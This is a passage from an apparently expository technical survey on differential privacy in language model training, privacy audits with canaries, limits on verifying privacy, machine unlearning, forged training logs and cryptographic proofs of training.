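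A larger batch dilutes the noise but also includes each person more often, which increases the privacy loss and requires more noise. With data from more people, each person appears in a smaller share of batches, so less noise is needed. McKenna and colleagues suggest that a billion-parameter model might need data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. VaultGemma achieved a much smaller ε at that size with roughly three times as much computation, but it protects sequences of text, not people. Its 13 trillion training tokens make up nearly 13 billion sequences, compared with the billion people in McKenna and colleagues' example.

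The most troubling recent evidence suggests that private training makes language models less factually accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the software found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though OpenAI trained it before the articles existed. VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 on AI topics, scoring 43.2% against 27.7%. The software did not always agree with human judges, but people also found more unsupported claims in the output of a separate model when it was fine-tuned with differential privacy than without it.

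Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a model that can recite a fact found in only one record has revealed something about that record. But Ramesh and colleagues found a loss well beyond that when they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, some of which appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Without privacy, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass, but at ε = 13 or below it learned none. The definition of differential privacy does not require this, because its guarantee weakens as a fact is repeated. If one copy is protected at ε = 13, 60 copies are protected only at ε = 780, which is no real protection. The noise in DP-SGD prevented the learning, and the same noise would do less harm in a dataset much larger than the one in this small experiment.

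Differential privacy seems to reduce performance less in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a non-private model on articles about AI. Afterward, 37.7% of its claims were accurate when they fine-tuned it without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so with ε = 8 it may have learned nothing useful from the articles.

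Researchers are still looking for more efficient methods. One approach correlates the noise across steps, so that later noise partly cancels earlier noise. Storing the earlier noise can take a lot of memory, because each step's noise has as many values as there are parameters being trained. *DP-λCGD* (2026) reports better results than DP-SGD from a version that needs little storage. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, try to reduce the work of choosing a learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Developers of ordinary models can find a good rate on a small model and use a known rule to adjust it for a larger one, but privacy noise grows with the model's width, which makes the rule fail. Their corrected rule worked on several types of network, including GPT-2.

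Improvements like these may have a limit. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that, under the standard worst-case assumptions, DP-SGD cannot have both very little noise and very strong privacy, and reports that the required noise makes models substantially less useful at practical scales. The proof does not rule out better results from other algorithms or under weaker definitions of privacy. However, Modi and colleagues judge that after a decade of research, no alternative has displaced DP-SGD in balancing provable privacy with usefulness.

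### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of contributing their data, but not from everything the data can reveal. Kifer and colleagues give the example of Facebook "likes", which correlate with political views and sexual orientation. A researcher could discover these correlations while fully satisfying differential privacy. Anyone could then make a good guess about the views or orientation of a user whose likes are public, even if that user was never in the study. Differential privacy does not protect against this inference, though the user might well wish that nobody had done the research.

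The guarantee also does not fully protect information that appears in many records. If a family's members all discuss one relative's illness, removing any one person's messages leaves the illness in the others. When k records are protected as a group, ε becomes as much as k times larger. Sinha and colleagues note that VaultGemma's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats each copy as separate. For a short document with seven copies, ε rises from 2 to 14, which would allow an attacker to go from even odds to 99.9999% certainty, and δ also increases. Most of the sources contributed a document fewer than three times.

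A developer who applies differential privacy only during fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. The model may already have memorized personal details from its pretraining text, and the privacy guarantee does not cover those.

The developer also chooses what counts as one record, such as a message, a month of activity, or everything a person has ever contributed. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that if a customer mentions the same bank account number in several chats, protecting each chat separately may not stop a model from memorizing the number. They recommend protecting whole users where possible. But the developer can usually identify only accounts, not people, so someone with two accounts may get an ε of 2 where the developer promised 1.

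Facebook faced this choice when it released data to researchers on the links its users shared. It protected single actions, such as one click or one "like", and set the privacy parameter so that 99% of users had taken few enough actions to get strong protection for all their actions combined. Kifer and colleagues, some of whom advised on the release, call this a principled compromise but point out that a company with a million real users could meet the 99% target by adding 99 million empty accounts to its database, without giving strong protection to any real user.

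## Privacy audits and what a passed audit shows

A hospital that trains a model with differential privacy can publish the privacy proof, but its patients still have to trust that the software does what the proof assumes. In a privacy audit, the auditor tests this by planting a special record, called a canary, in the training data and trying to tell from the finished model whether the canary was there. If the auditor succeeds more often than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false.

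### Turning an attack into a bound on ε

The bound follows from the definition of differential privacy in one step. Let D be the hospital's dataset and D′ the same dataset plus the canary. The auditor settles on a rule for looking at a model and answering "present" or "absent", such as answering "present" whenever the model's loss on the canary is below some threshold. Let S be the set of models that lead to the answer "present". The probability that training on D′ produces a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR), and the probability that training on D does so is its false-positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

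TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an auditor who raises false alarms 1% of the time can detect the canary at most 2.7% of the time, whatever rule the auditor uses. An auditor who detects it 10% of the time with the same false-alarm rate has shown that ε is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The same argument applied to "absent" answers gives a second bound, ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), where FPR is the false-alarm rate and TPR is the detection rate. The auditor can use whichever bound is larger.

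A privacy proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the software contains a mistake.

The auditor has to estimate both rates by training many models. Suppose δ = 0 and the auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without. The attack outputs "present" for 300 of the models with the canary and 25 of those without. The estimated true-positive rate is 60% and the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, so the estimate of ε is ln 12, or about 2.5. Because chance could have affected these counts, the auditor computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each rate, which is a range of probabilities that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The true-positive rate is above 55.6% and the false-positive rate is below 7.3%, each with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence,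 so with that confidence ε is at least ln(55.6/7.3), or about 2.0.

If the attack is perfect, with 500 hits and no false alarms, the intervals put the true-positive rate above 99.3% and the false-positive rate below 0.74%. This certifies only that ε is at least about 4.9, so an audit of a thousand models cannot refute a claim of ε = 8, even if the process always reveals whether the canary was present. Even then, refuting the claim would take about 11,000 models with the canary and another 11,000 without it. The highest ε an audit can certify grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

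A low result in a privacy audit may mean that the process is private, that the attack was weak, or that the auditor trained too few models.

### Stronger attacks

Much of the research on auditing has gone into making attacks stronger. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) recount in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* that Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea designed canaries in 2020 to be as easy to detect as possible. In one design, they placed the canary along the direction in which the training data vary least, where ordinary records do little to mask its effect.

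In 2021, Nasr and several co-authors compared attackers with different powers. The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD, the training method that clips gradients and adds noise, allows for an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model and can choose the canary's gradient. Against attackers with those powers, the audit's lower bound on ε reached the proof's upper bound, so better mathematics could not establish a much smaller ε under the same assumptions. In 2023, Nasr and a larger group published an audit that examines individual training steps as well as the end result.

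Real attackers usually have less control and access. They may be able to contribute a record but not choose its gradient, and they may see only the final model. Modi and colleagues report that more recent audits have also come within about 30% of the proved ε in settings like this, although some used statistical shortcuts that exaggerate the result.

### Auditing with a single training run

Audits of this kind often take thousands of training runs, as Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*. That many runs is impractical for a large language model. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit with one run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by the model's loss on it. The auditor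 then guesses that the canaries with the best scores were in the data and those with the worst scores were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

If the process has privacy parameter ε and δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is the same limit as for an attacker who starts at even odds, so for ε = ln 3 it is 75%. All the guesses depend on the same model, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. Steinke and colleagues proved that the chance of getting many guesses right is still no higher than if each canary's coin flip had gone through its own separate coin-flip survey. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.25.

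They tried this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a proved ε of 4, giving the auditor access to every intermediate version of the model. The audit certified an ε of 1.8, and the canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Auditors who see only the final model do worse. Modi and colleagues used a one-run audit with 500 mislabeled images on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 10, and it certified an ε of 0.2.

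Part of the gap comes from how the 2023 analysis handles δ, which adds an allowance of up to 2mδ to the probability of error, where m is the number of canaries. With 5,000 canaries and δ = 10⁻⁵, that could be 10%, twice the 5% the auditor wants to allow, though it is usually much smaller. Xiang and colleagues avoid this allowance by proving that guesses based on one shared model can never beat guesses made through separate, independent channels. They also account for the canaries the auditor doesn't guess about. An auditor who guesses about only one canary out of an enormous number will choose the one with the clearest score and should almost always be right, but earlier analyses treated this guess like one about a randomly chosen canary. Xiang and colleagues report tight results for several standard algorithms, including the noisy sum over a random batch that DP-SGD computes at each step.

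Turning each score into a guess also discards information, since a canary with an extreme score and one with a slightly high score both become "present". *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores. At every training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction, and it adds up these measurements over the run. The totals form one bell curve for absent canaries and another for present ones. The auditor estimates both curves and calculates the smallest ε consistent with them. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 8, this method certified an ε of about 6.7. On the same task, the 2023 method certified about 3.3, and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri certified about 4.7.

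Agrawal and colleagues then planted errors in the training software, basing them on mistakes developers have made. In each case the software still reported an ε of 8.

| Planted error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
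| Twice as many steps as the noise was set for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the privacy calculation | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only if it certifies that ε is greater than the claimed 8. The newest method caught all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method caught two, and the 2023 method caught none. An auditor who used the 2023 method would have passed software with a true ε of 22. An ε of 22 allows probability ratios of up to e²², which is more than three billion, while an ε of 8 allows ratios of up to about 3,000.

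The newer method gains power by assuming that the scores follow bell curves, an assumption the 2023 method does not need. Agrawal and colleagues have good evidence that this holds in DP-SGD, where each score is the sum of thousands of noisy steps, and it still held when they planted errors. A more unusual bug might break the assumption, and the certified figure could then be too high or too low.

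A guessing audit that randomizes all its canaries at once can miss some leaks, however many canaries the auditor plants. For example, a process might publish only whether the number of records is odd or even. An attacker who knows every other record can tell with certainty whether the last one is there, so the process has no finite ε. But an auditor who flipped a coin to decide whether to include each of 1,000 canaries learns almost nothing from "odd", because each canary is still equally likely to be in or out. Another example is a process that publishes its whole dataset in one run out of a thousand, since a single run will most likely look harmless. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, study how much of an algorithm's true ε this kind of guessing can recover, both when the auditor has to guess about every canary and when the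 auditor can abstain.

Researchers are still improving the other parts of the method. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) addresses the design of the canaries, and *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) addresses the attack that scores them. *UniAud* (2025) starts from the observation that one-run audits use less compute but lose power in exchange, especially as the number of canaries grows.

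### How an audit refuted a published claim

In 2022, researchers published a private training method called backpropagation clipping, along with its code. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method reached 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, far better than any earlier method. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited it in *Debugging Differential Privacy*.

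Their canary was an image of a digit with the wrong label and a small checkerboard in one corner. They chose the image by trying 25 candidates on 1,000 models each, and used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold below which the attack would classify the image as present in the training data. They then discarded all of these models, because testing the attack on the models used to tune it would have made it look better than it was.

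Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without. The attack answered "present" for 4,922 models that had the canary and for 174 that did not. By most standards the attack was weak, since it missed the canary 95% of the time and its overall accuracy was about 52%. But the answer "present" was 28 times as likely with the canary as without it, and the claimed ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. Using confidence intervals with a chance of error below one in ten billion, they certified that ε was at least 2.79, about 13 times the claimed value.

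They could have refuted the claim with far less work. They estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject an ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence, which would take about eight hours on a single graphics processor.

The program added too little noise because it divided by the batch size twice. The noise has to match the largest change that one record can make to the batch's gradient. The program averaged the loss over the batch, which divided each record's gradient by the batch size before clipping. The developers assumed that clipping came first, so they divided the largest possible change by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small.

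The developers accepted the finding and began fixing the code. With the right amount of noise, the method is significantly less accurate, so at least some of its apparent advantage had come from the missing noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that would have caught the developers' mistake, which is to confirm that the gradient of a batch is never larger than the batch size multiplied by the largest change the developers claim one record can make.

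The audit worked because the canary happened to be a good one. Tramèr and colleagues point out that failing to detect it would not have shown that the model was private, because the privacy guarantee covers every possible record and they had tried only a few.

### Why confirming privacy costs so much

A verifier could try to get around this by testing more records and running the algorithm more often. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, worked out how many runs that would take. Their verifier can choose any database, run the algorithm on it and look at the output. It should accept any algorithm that meets the guarantee and reject any that misses it by more than a tolerance α, and it should be right at least two thirds of the time. If an algorithm misses by less than α, either answer is acceptable.

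Verifying privacy is provably at least as hard as breaking it. If r runs on each database are enough for the verifier, then for any algorithm that misses the guarantee by more than α, there are two neighboring databases that an attacker can tell apart using r outputs.

The proof shows how to use the verifier in an attack. Suppose an attacker has r outputs and wants to know whether they came from database D or its neighbor D′. The attacker runs the algorithm r more times on D and gives the verifier both sets of outputs, presented as one algorithm's outputs on two neighboring databases. If the original outputs came from D, both sets have the same distribution, as they would under perfect privacy, so the verifier will probably accept. If they came from D′, the two distributions differ by more than the guarantee allows, so the verifier will probably reject. The attacker can therefore use the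 verifier's decision to infer which database produced the original outputs.

Only a weak privacy guarantee can be verified from a small number of outputs. An algorithm that narrowly misses a strong guarantee still leaks very little in each run, so an attacker needs a great many outputs to tell two neighboring databases apart, and the verifier needs at least as many.

Gilbert and McMillan also calculated the number of runs for particular cases. In the table, n is the number of different outputs the algorithm can produce, and β is the smallest probability it gives to any output on any database. The table leaves out constant factors and factors that depend only on ε.

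| Guarantee | Runs per database, with no description of the algorithm | Runs per database, with a full but untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | No finite number is enough | At least 1/(βα²), at most ln n/(α²β²) |
| δ > 0 | At least 1/α² and at least nearly n, at most n/α² | At most √n/α² |

When δ = 0, the guarantee also covers outputs that almost never occur. An algorithm might print a patient's name in one in 10²⁰ runs if she is in the database, and never otherwise. A verifier who fixes the number of runs in advance can't rule out such a leak, because it could always be rarer. A description of the algorithm helps only if every output has a reasonable probability.

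Allowing a positive δ makes verification possible, because the guarantee then permits leaks that are rare enough. But developers want δ to be tiny, and Gilbert and McMillan take 10⁻⁸ as typical. Here α is the tolerance on δ, so distinguishing a δ of 10⁻⁸ from one twice as large requires an α of about 10⁻⁸. The term 1/α² then comes to 10¹⁶ runs for each database. Tramèr and colleagues could train two of their small digit classifiers a minute on one graphics processor, and at that speed 10¹⁶ runs would take almost ten billion years. With a tolerance of 0.01, the term falls to 10,000 runs, but the verifier may then accept an algorithm that publishes each patient's record with a probability of 1%.

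The number of possible outputs, n, is an even bigger obstacle for machine learning. A toy model with ten 16-bit parameters can take about 10⁴⁸ values. Auditors avoid this problem by converting each model to a single answer, "present" or "absent". This reduces n to 2, but the audit then covers only one attack on one pair of databases.

Gilbert and McMillan conclude that somebody has to compromise. The verifier can accept a weaker guarantee, for example one that may fail for a small share of databases as well as for rare outputs. Or the algorithm's owner can reveal more about it. A full description reduces the number of runs for a positive δ from about n to about √n, even if the verifier doesn't trust the description. The owner could go further and hand over the source code, so that the verifier can check the proof against it. (This still leaves open whether that code produced the model in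 question, which cryptographic proofs of training are meant to establish.)

Some claims about pairs of runs are easier to check. Suppose the hospital claims that its training is reproducible, meaning that two runs with the same data and the same random choices give identical models at least 99% of the time. A verifier can train 300 pairs of models and see directly whether each pair matches. If they all do, the rule of three puts the rate of mismatches below about 1%, however many parameters the models have.

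Claims about reproducibility and privacy both concern how one run compares with another, but rare events matter more for privacy. A leak too rare to show up in 300 runs can be enough to violate a privacy guarantee, whereas a mismatch that rare among pairs of runs hardly affects a claim that 99% of pairs match. No single pair of outputs can prove that a process isn't private, although two different models are enough to prove a mismatch.

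### A filter that brings audits down to zero

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues described a version of DP-SGD that keeps the same provable ε but reduces the results of existing audits to about zero in most settings. After each pass through the data, their program scores every record by the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the record influences the model. It then drops the five highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. After 100 passes, this had removed 8.3% of the images in MNIST and 10% of those in CIFAR-10.

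The filter does not change the provable ε. Each record's score depends only on that record and the current model, which is already private. If two datasets differ by one record and the program drops the same number of top-scoring records from each, the remaining datasets still differ by at most one record. The ordinary DP-SGD proof therefore still applies.

To audit the filtered version, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without for each setting. On MNIST, with a provable ε of 10, the filter reduced the measured ε from 3.7 to 0 when the canary was a blank image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the measured ε from 2.9 to 0 with Jagielski and colleagues' canary. But with a mislabeled digit as the canary, the measured ε fell only from 2.45 to 0.69, and in a few settings it rose slightly, perhaps by chance. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings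 and by about 4.6 in the other.

Modi and colleagues accept that this could mean either that the filtered process is more private than anyone can prove or that the audits miss some kinds of leak.

Some evidence suggests that the filter provides real privacy. It usually drops the canary early in training, before the model has memorized it, and records the model has not memorized are hard to detect. Modi and colleagues also tried to design a canary that would evade the filter. At best, they delayed its removal from about the sixth of a hundred passes to the seventeenth, and the filter reduced the measured ε of their most evasive canary from 1.96 to 0. They also found no sign on MNIST that removing the most exposed records made other records easy to detect.

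On the other hand, auditors choose canaries because they are unusual, and the filter removes unusual records. To get around this, Modi and colleagues let an attacker set the gradients of 500 canaries directly and keep them just below the level at which the filter would drop them. This attack did much better, with a measured ε of about 27 with or without the filter. In another attack, the canaries formed two groups that pulled the model in opposite directions, so their effects nearly canceled. The filter removed one group, leaving the other's effect uncanceled, and the measured ε rose from 4.4 to 27.

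These figures measure the protection of hundreds of records as a group, so they are consistent with the provable ε of 10. The attacker also needs to know the filter's settings and to control gradients, which someone who only contributes records cannot do. Modi and colleagues tried to reproduce the canceling attack with ordinary inputs and failed.

The audits are also less informative than their headline figures suggest. For their main results, Modi and colleagues, like several earlier auditors, used the same models to choose the attack's threshold and to measure its success, and assumed that the privacy loss follows a Gaussian distribution. Both shortcuts can inflate the measured ε, which was reasonable for testing a defense because it makes the defense look worse. In one of their stricter analyses, they chose the threshold using half of the models, measured success on the rest, and did not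 assume a distribution. The measured ε for ordinary DP-SGD without any filter was then exactly zero in 21 of 25 settings and no higher than 0.4 in the others.

Attackers with enough power have shown that ordinary DP-SGD can leak about as much as its proof allows. If a strict audit with 400 models still gives ordinary DP-SGD a zero most of the time, a zero for the filtered version is very weak evidence of extra privacy. The gap in the headline results is more informative because the same shortcuts applied to both versions, and it suggests that the filter does protect the kinds of records that existing attacks can find. But ε is a worst-case figure, and nothing in these experiments shows that the worst case has improved, so a hospital that used the filter should still tell its patients that ε is 10.

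The filter's protection also has a downside for unusual groups. Modi and colleagues tested it on colored digits, where most images in each class had one color and a minority had another. When the minority made up 0.5% of each class, the filter removed all of it. At 5%, the filter removed between a fifth and a little over a quarter of it. If a filter removes unusual patients' data from training, the model cannot reveal much about those patients, but it may also work poorly for them.

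Modi and colleagues propose that developers treat the measured ε as a target alongside the provable one. They expect this to push auditors to invent better attacks, and it may. In the meantime, it would make passed audits harder to interpret, because if a developer tries several designs and keeps the one with the lowest audit score, the score partly reflects how well that design evades current attacks.

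### Where audits are useful

Audits are most useful for finding bugs. A small software error can destroy the privacy guarantee while the model still works normally, or even better than it should, and an audit can catch the error without anyone reading the code. It makes sense to test the audit before relying on it by planting a known error and checking that the audit finds it, as Agrawal and colleagues did. If an audit can detect noise that is half as large as it should be, a later pass is good evidence against errors of that kind and size.

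Auditors who can look inside the software have an advantage. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs are poorly suited to modern private algorithms, which chain together many different components. It proposes a "privacy debugger" for developers to use while writing the software. The check that Tramèr and colleagues recommend also relies on internal access, since it examines one intermediate quantity, and it needs no attack.

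Audits can also help researchers decide where to direct their effort. If an audit using an attacker with realistic powers gets close to the proved ε, a cleverer proof will not help, and improving privacy requires changing the algorithm. If the gap is wide, either the proof or the attack could be improved.

Most models come with no privacy proof, so an audit may be the only available measure of their privacy. The developer may also have no interest in planting canaries for an outside auditor. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for models that are already public, which compares records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. The paper likens this to an observational study in medicine, as opposed to a randomized trial. Because the records were not randomly assigned, the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, if all the training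 articles date from before 2025 and all the others from after it, an auditor could sort them by date without learning anything from the model. The method has to correct for such differences, and its result is only as reliable as that correction.

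## Deleted training data and proofs of how a model was trained

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a patient, but it does not remove her record from the training data. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Machine unlearning is meant to extend that right to models already trained on the data.

In exact unlearning, the developer discards the model and trains a new one without the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues describe a way to do this with less computation, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs. After a deletion, only the model whose shard held the record needs retraining. With 20 equal shards, retraining takes a twentieth of the work, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data.

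In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing parameters instead. One method logs how much each batch changed the parameters during training and later subtracts the changes from batches that held the deleted record. This does not quite undo the record's influence, because the record also affected the starting parameters for every later step. Developers often judge such methods by how close the result is to a retrained model.

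### The same model with and without a record

Thudi and colleagues argue that no comparison of parameters can establish deletion, because different batches can produce the same training step. In the one-number blood-pressure model, for example, two readings of 132 replaced readings of 130 and 134. If every batch that held the deleted record could be replaced by one without it that produces the same step, the same final model could have come from data without the record. The existing model would then already count as unlearned by the standard of approximate unlearning, and its owner could comply by doing nothing. They conclude that the standard must be wrong and that deletion has to be a property of the training process.

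The toy example establishes that conclusion, but how much the conclusion matters in practice depends on how common substitutes are. Thudi and colleagues prove that close substitutes become likely as batches grow. Let σ² be the variance in the updated parameters when a step uses one random record, summed over all parameters. Averaging over b records divides this variance by b. By Chebyshev's inequality, a batch's result lies more than ε from the expected result with probability at most σ²/(bε²).

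Suppose readings have a standard deviation of 15. With a step size of 0.1, σ² is 9. For batches of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability that a batch's result differs from the average result by 0.1 or more is at most 9%, so two independent batches give results within 0.2 of each other at least 83% of the time. An owner who can try many batches will get much closer. In a large network, however, σ² is a sum over billions of parameters, and the bound may be too loose to be useful at ordinary batch sizes.

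The patient may still have a complaint even if the two models are identical. She may object to the hospital having used her record at all, in which case the history matters whatever the parameters are. Or she may worry about what the model reveals. The standard is too weak to address that worry, because it requires only that training without her record *could* have produced the model. Training on contrived substitutes could produce a model that recites her name, and that model would meet the standard even though nobody would say her record had been deleted from it.

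A better standard would compare the distribution over models with the one that training without her data would have produced, as some definitions of approximate unlearning do. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could choose substitute batches with whatever probabilities reproduce the original distribution. But the owner would then no longer be drawing batches at random, so the reply works only if the definition doesn't specify the sampling rule. A differentially private process with a small ε comes close to meeting the stricter definition without retraining, since one record barely changes its distribution over models. That protection weakens as more people ask for deletion.

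### Forging a training log

The hospital could offer a training log as evidence. Jia and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The log contains saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, with the batches and settings used between them. A checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the logged step, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. The checker accepts small differences because numbers are rounded differently on different hardware.

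Jia and colleagues designed the log to expose people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief has to invent a whole training history, but an owner who wants to fake a deletion already has the real one and only needs to alter the steps that used the record.

Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using the MNIST digits. To replace a training step that had used the deleted image, their program drew random batches from the other images, computed the step each would have produced, and kept the closest match. Over 100 trials with batches of 1,000 images, the forged step ended about 10⁻⁶ from the logged checkpoint. When the program could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the distance far more than a larger pool of images did.

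Forging can take more computation than retraining. One pass through MNIST takes 60 batches of this size, and the deleted image appears in one of them, so forging takes more if the program tries more than 60 candidates for that step. Forging does save computation on larger datasets, where a pass may take many thousands of batches. It also lets the owner keep a model that already works.

A checker would notice an error of 10⁻⁶ only if the tolerance were smaller than that. Suppose the hospital has to replace the reading of 130 and the nearest one it has is 129.9. The step then ends at 122.39 instead of 122.4. A checker who tolerates differences of 0.05 accepts this, and one who tolerates 0.001 rejects it. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ for several types of network. The errors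 from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so a checker who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would catch them.

Eliminating the error appears to be much harder. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks, producing an exact forgery requires solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but a usable one must also be valid data, with pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

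In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) study how rare forging records are by considering all possible records whose gradient is within ε of the deleted record's. In the one-number model, these are the readings within ε/2 of the original. Each additional measurement in a record usually has to match too. Under mild conditions, the volume of this set of records shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a record and r is the number of directions in which changing the record hardly changes the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of ten billion.

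A random draw from well-behaved data will therefore almost never produce a forging record. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger has to construct one deliberately and that statistical tests could flag it as unnatural.

This makes it more plausible that a checker could catch a false log, but two gaps remain. First, their result for batches covers replacing only the deleted record, whereas Thudi and colleagues' program replaced the whole batch. Even 1,024 records can form about 3 × 10²³ different batches of ten, and every record in such a batch is genuine, so a test for unnatural records would find nothing. Second, real datasets contain duplicates and near-duplicates, which a smooth distribution rules out. If two patients have the same readings, one record can replace the other with no error.

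If an owner submits only a finished model, an auditor has no training log to check and must judge deletion from the parameters. The parameters can't settle the question if even one substitute training set, differing in whether it includes the deleted data, would have produced the same model, however rare such substitutes are.

### Replaying the training

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that earlier work had found another way to cheat, by faking a log with less computation than training takes. They conclude that nobody can make the checks provably robust without a better understanding of how optimization works in deep learning.

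A checker who replays only some of the steps can also miss the altered ones. If the owner altered k steps and the checker replays each step with probability p, the checker misses all k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For a record used once in each of 100 passes, k = 100. Replaying 1% of the steps then misses all the altered ones 37% of the time, and replaying 5% misses them all 0.6% of the time. But if somebody added harmful data in only one step, replaying 5% would miss it 95% of the time.

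The tolerance is another weakness, and it exists because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different processor models combine the pieces in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a computation that comes out as 0 on one Nvidia processor and 0.0020 on another. A checker who used different hardware and insisted on an exact match would reject accurate logs.

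In 2026 the company Gensyn removed this source of error for a whole language model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fixes the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data, so that a laptop and a cluster get bit-for-bit identical results. Anyone can download the data and checkpoints and replay a training step. The checker needs no tolerance for numerical differences, so it rejects an approximate forgery, though it would still accept an exact duplicate.

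At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying the entire training run on a single H100, the processor they trained on, would take about two and a half years. They suggest dividing the steps among many volunteers. The method also requires publishing the training data, which a hospital cannot do.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a signed log and replays randomly chosen steps during training. Storing every checkpoint would take a lot of space, so the software records a short fingerprint, made by projecting the parameters onto fixed directions. If a trainer cheats by changing only a few parameters, the fingerprint will almost certainly change, and changes to many parameters are easier to catch in a replay. A checker can use the log to show that training used a certain record or, if the training data are open, that it did not. In the practical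 version, the checker has to trust a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it.

### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could convince the patients without showing them the data. The hospital first publishes commitments to its dataset and model. A commitment is a short code that matches only the file it was made from and reveals nothing about that file's contents. The hospital then proves that running a stated algorithm on the committed dataset produces the committed model. Its software rewrites the training as a huge set of additions and multiplications and constructs a proof that all of them are correct. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

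Zero-knowledge proofs of training can also cover deletion. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a hidden bit to each record, 1 for keep and 0 for delete. Retraining multiplies each record's contribution by its bit, so a deleted record contributes nothing. A later round can change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1, so the owner can't secretly restore a deleted record.

A proof that every training step is correct does not prevent forgery, because the owner could still choose which records go into each batch. Wang and colleagues therefore require the owner to draw batches with a verifiable random function, whose output looks random but comes with a proof that nobody tampered with it. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, this limits the owner to about 100 batches per pass, instead of 3 × 10²³ possible ones. They do not calculate the remaining chance of a successful forgery.

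Random batches do not help with near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues add a proof that flags any remaining record whose gradient is very close to the deleted record's, but it is unclear what to do with the flagged records. Deleting them could infringe the rights of the people they belong to, and someone could request deletions to force other people's data out of the model.

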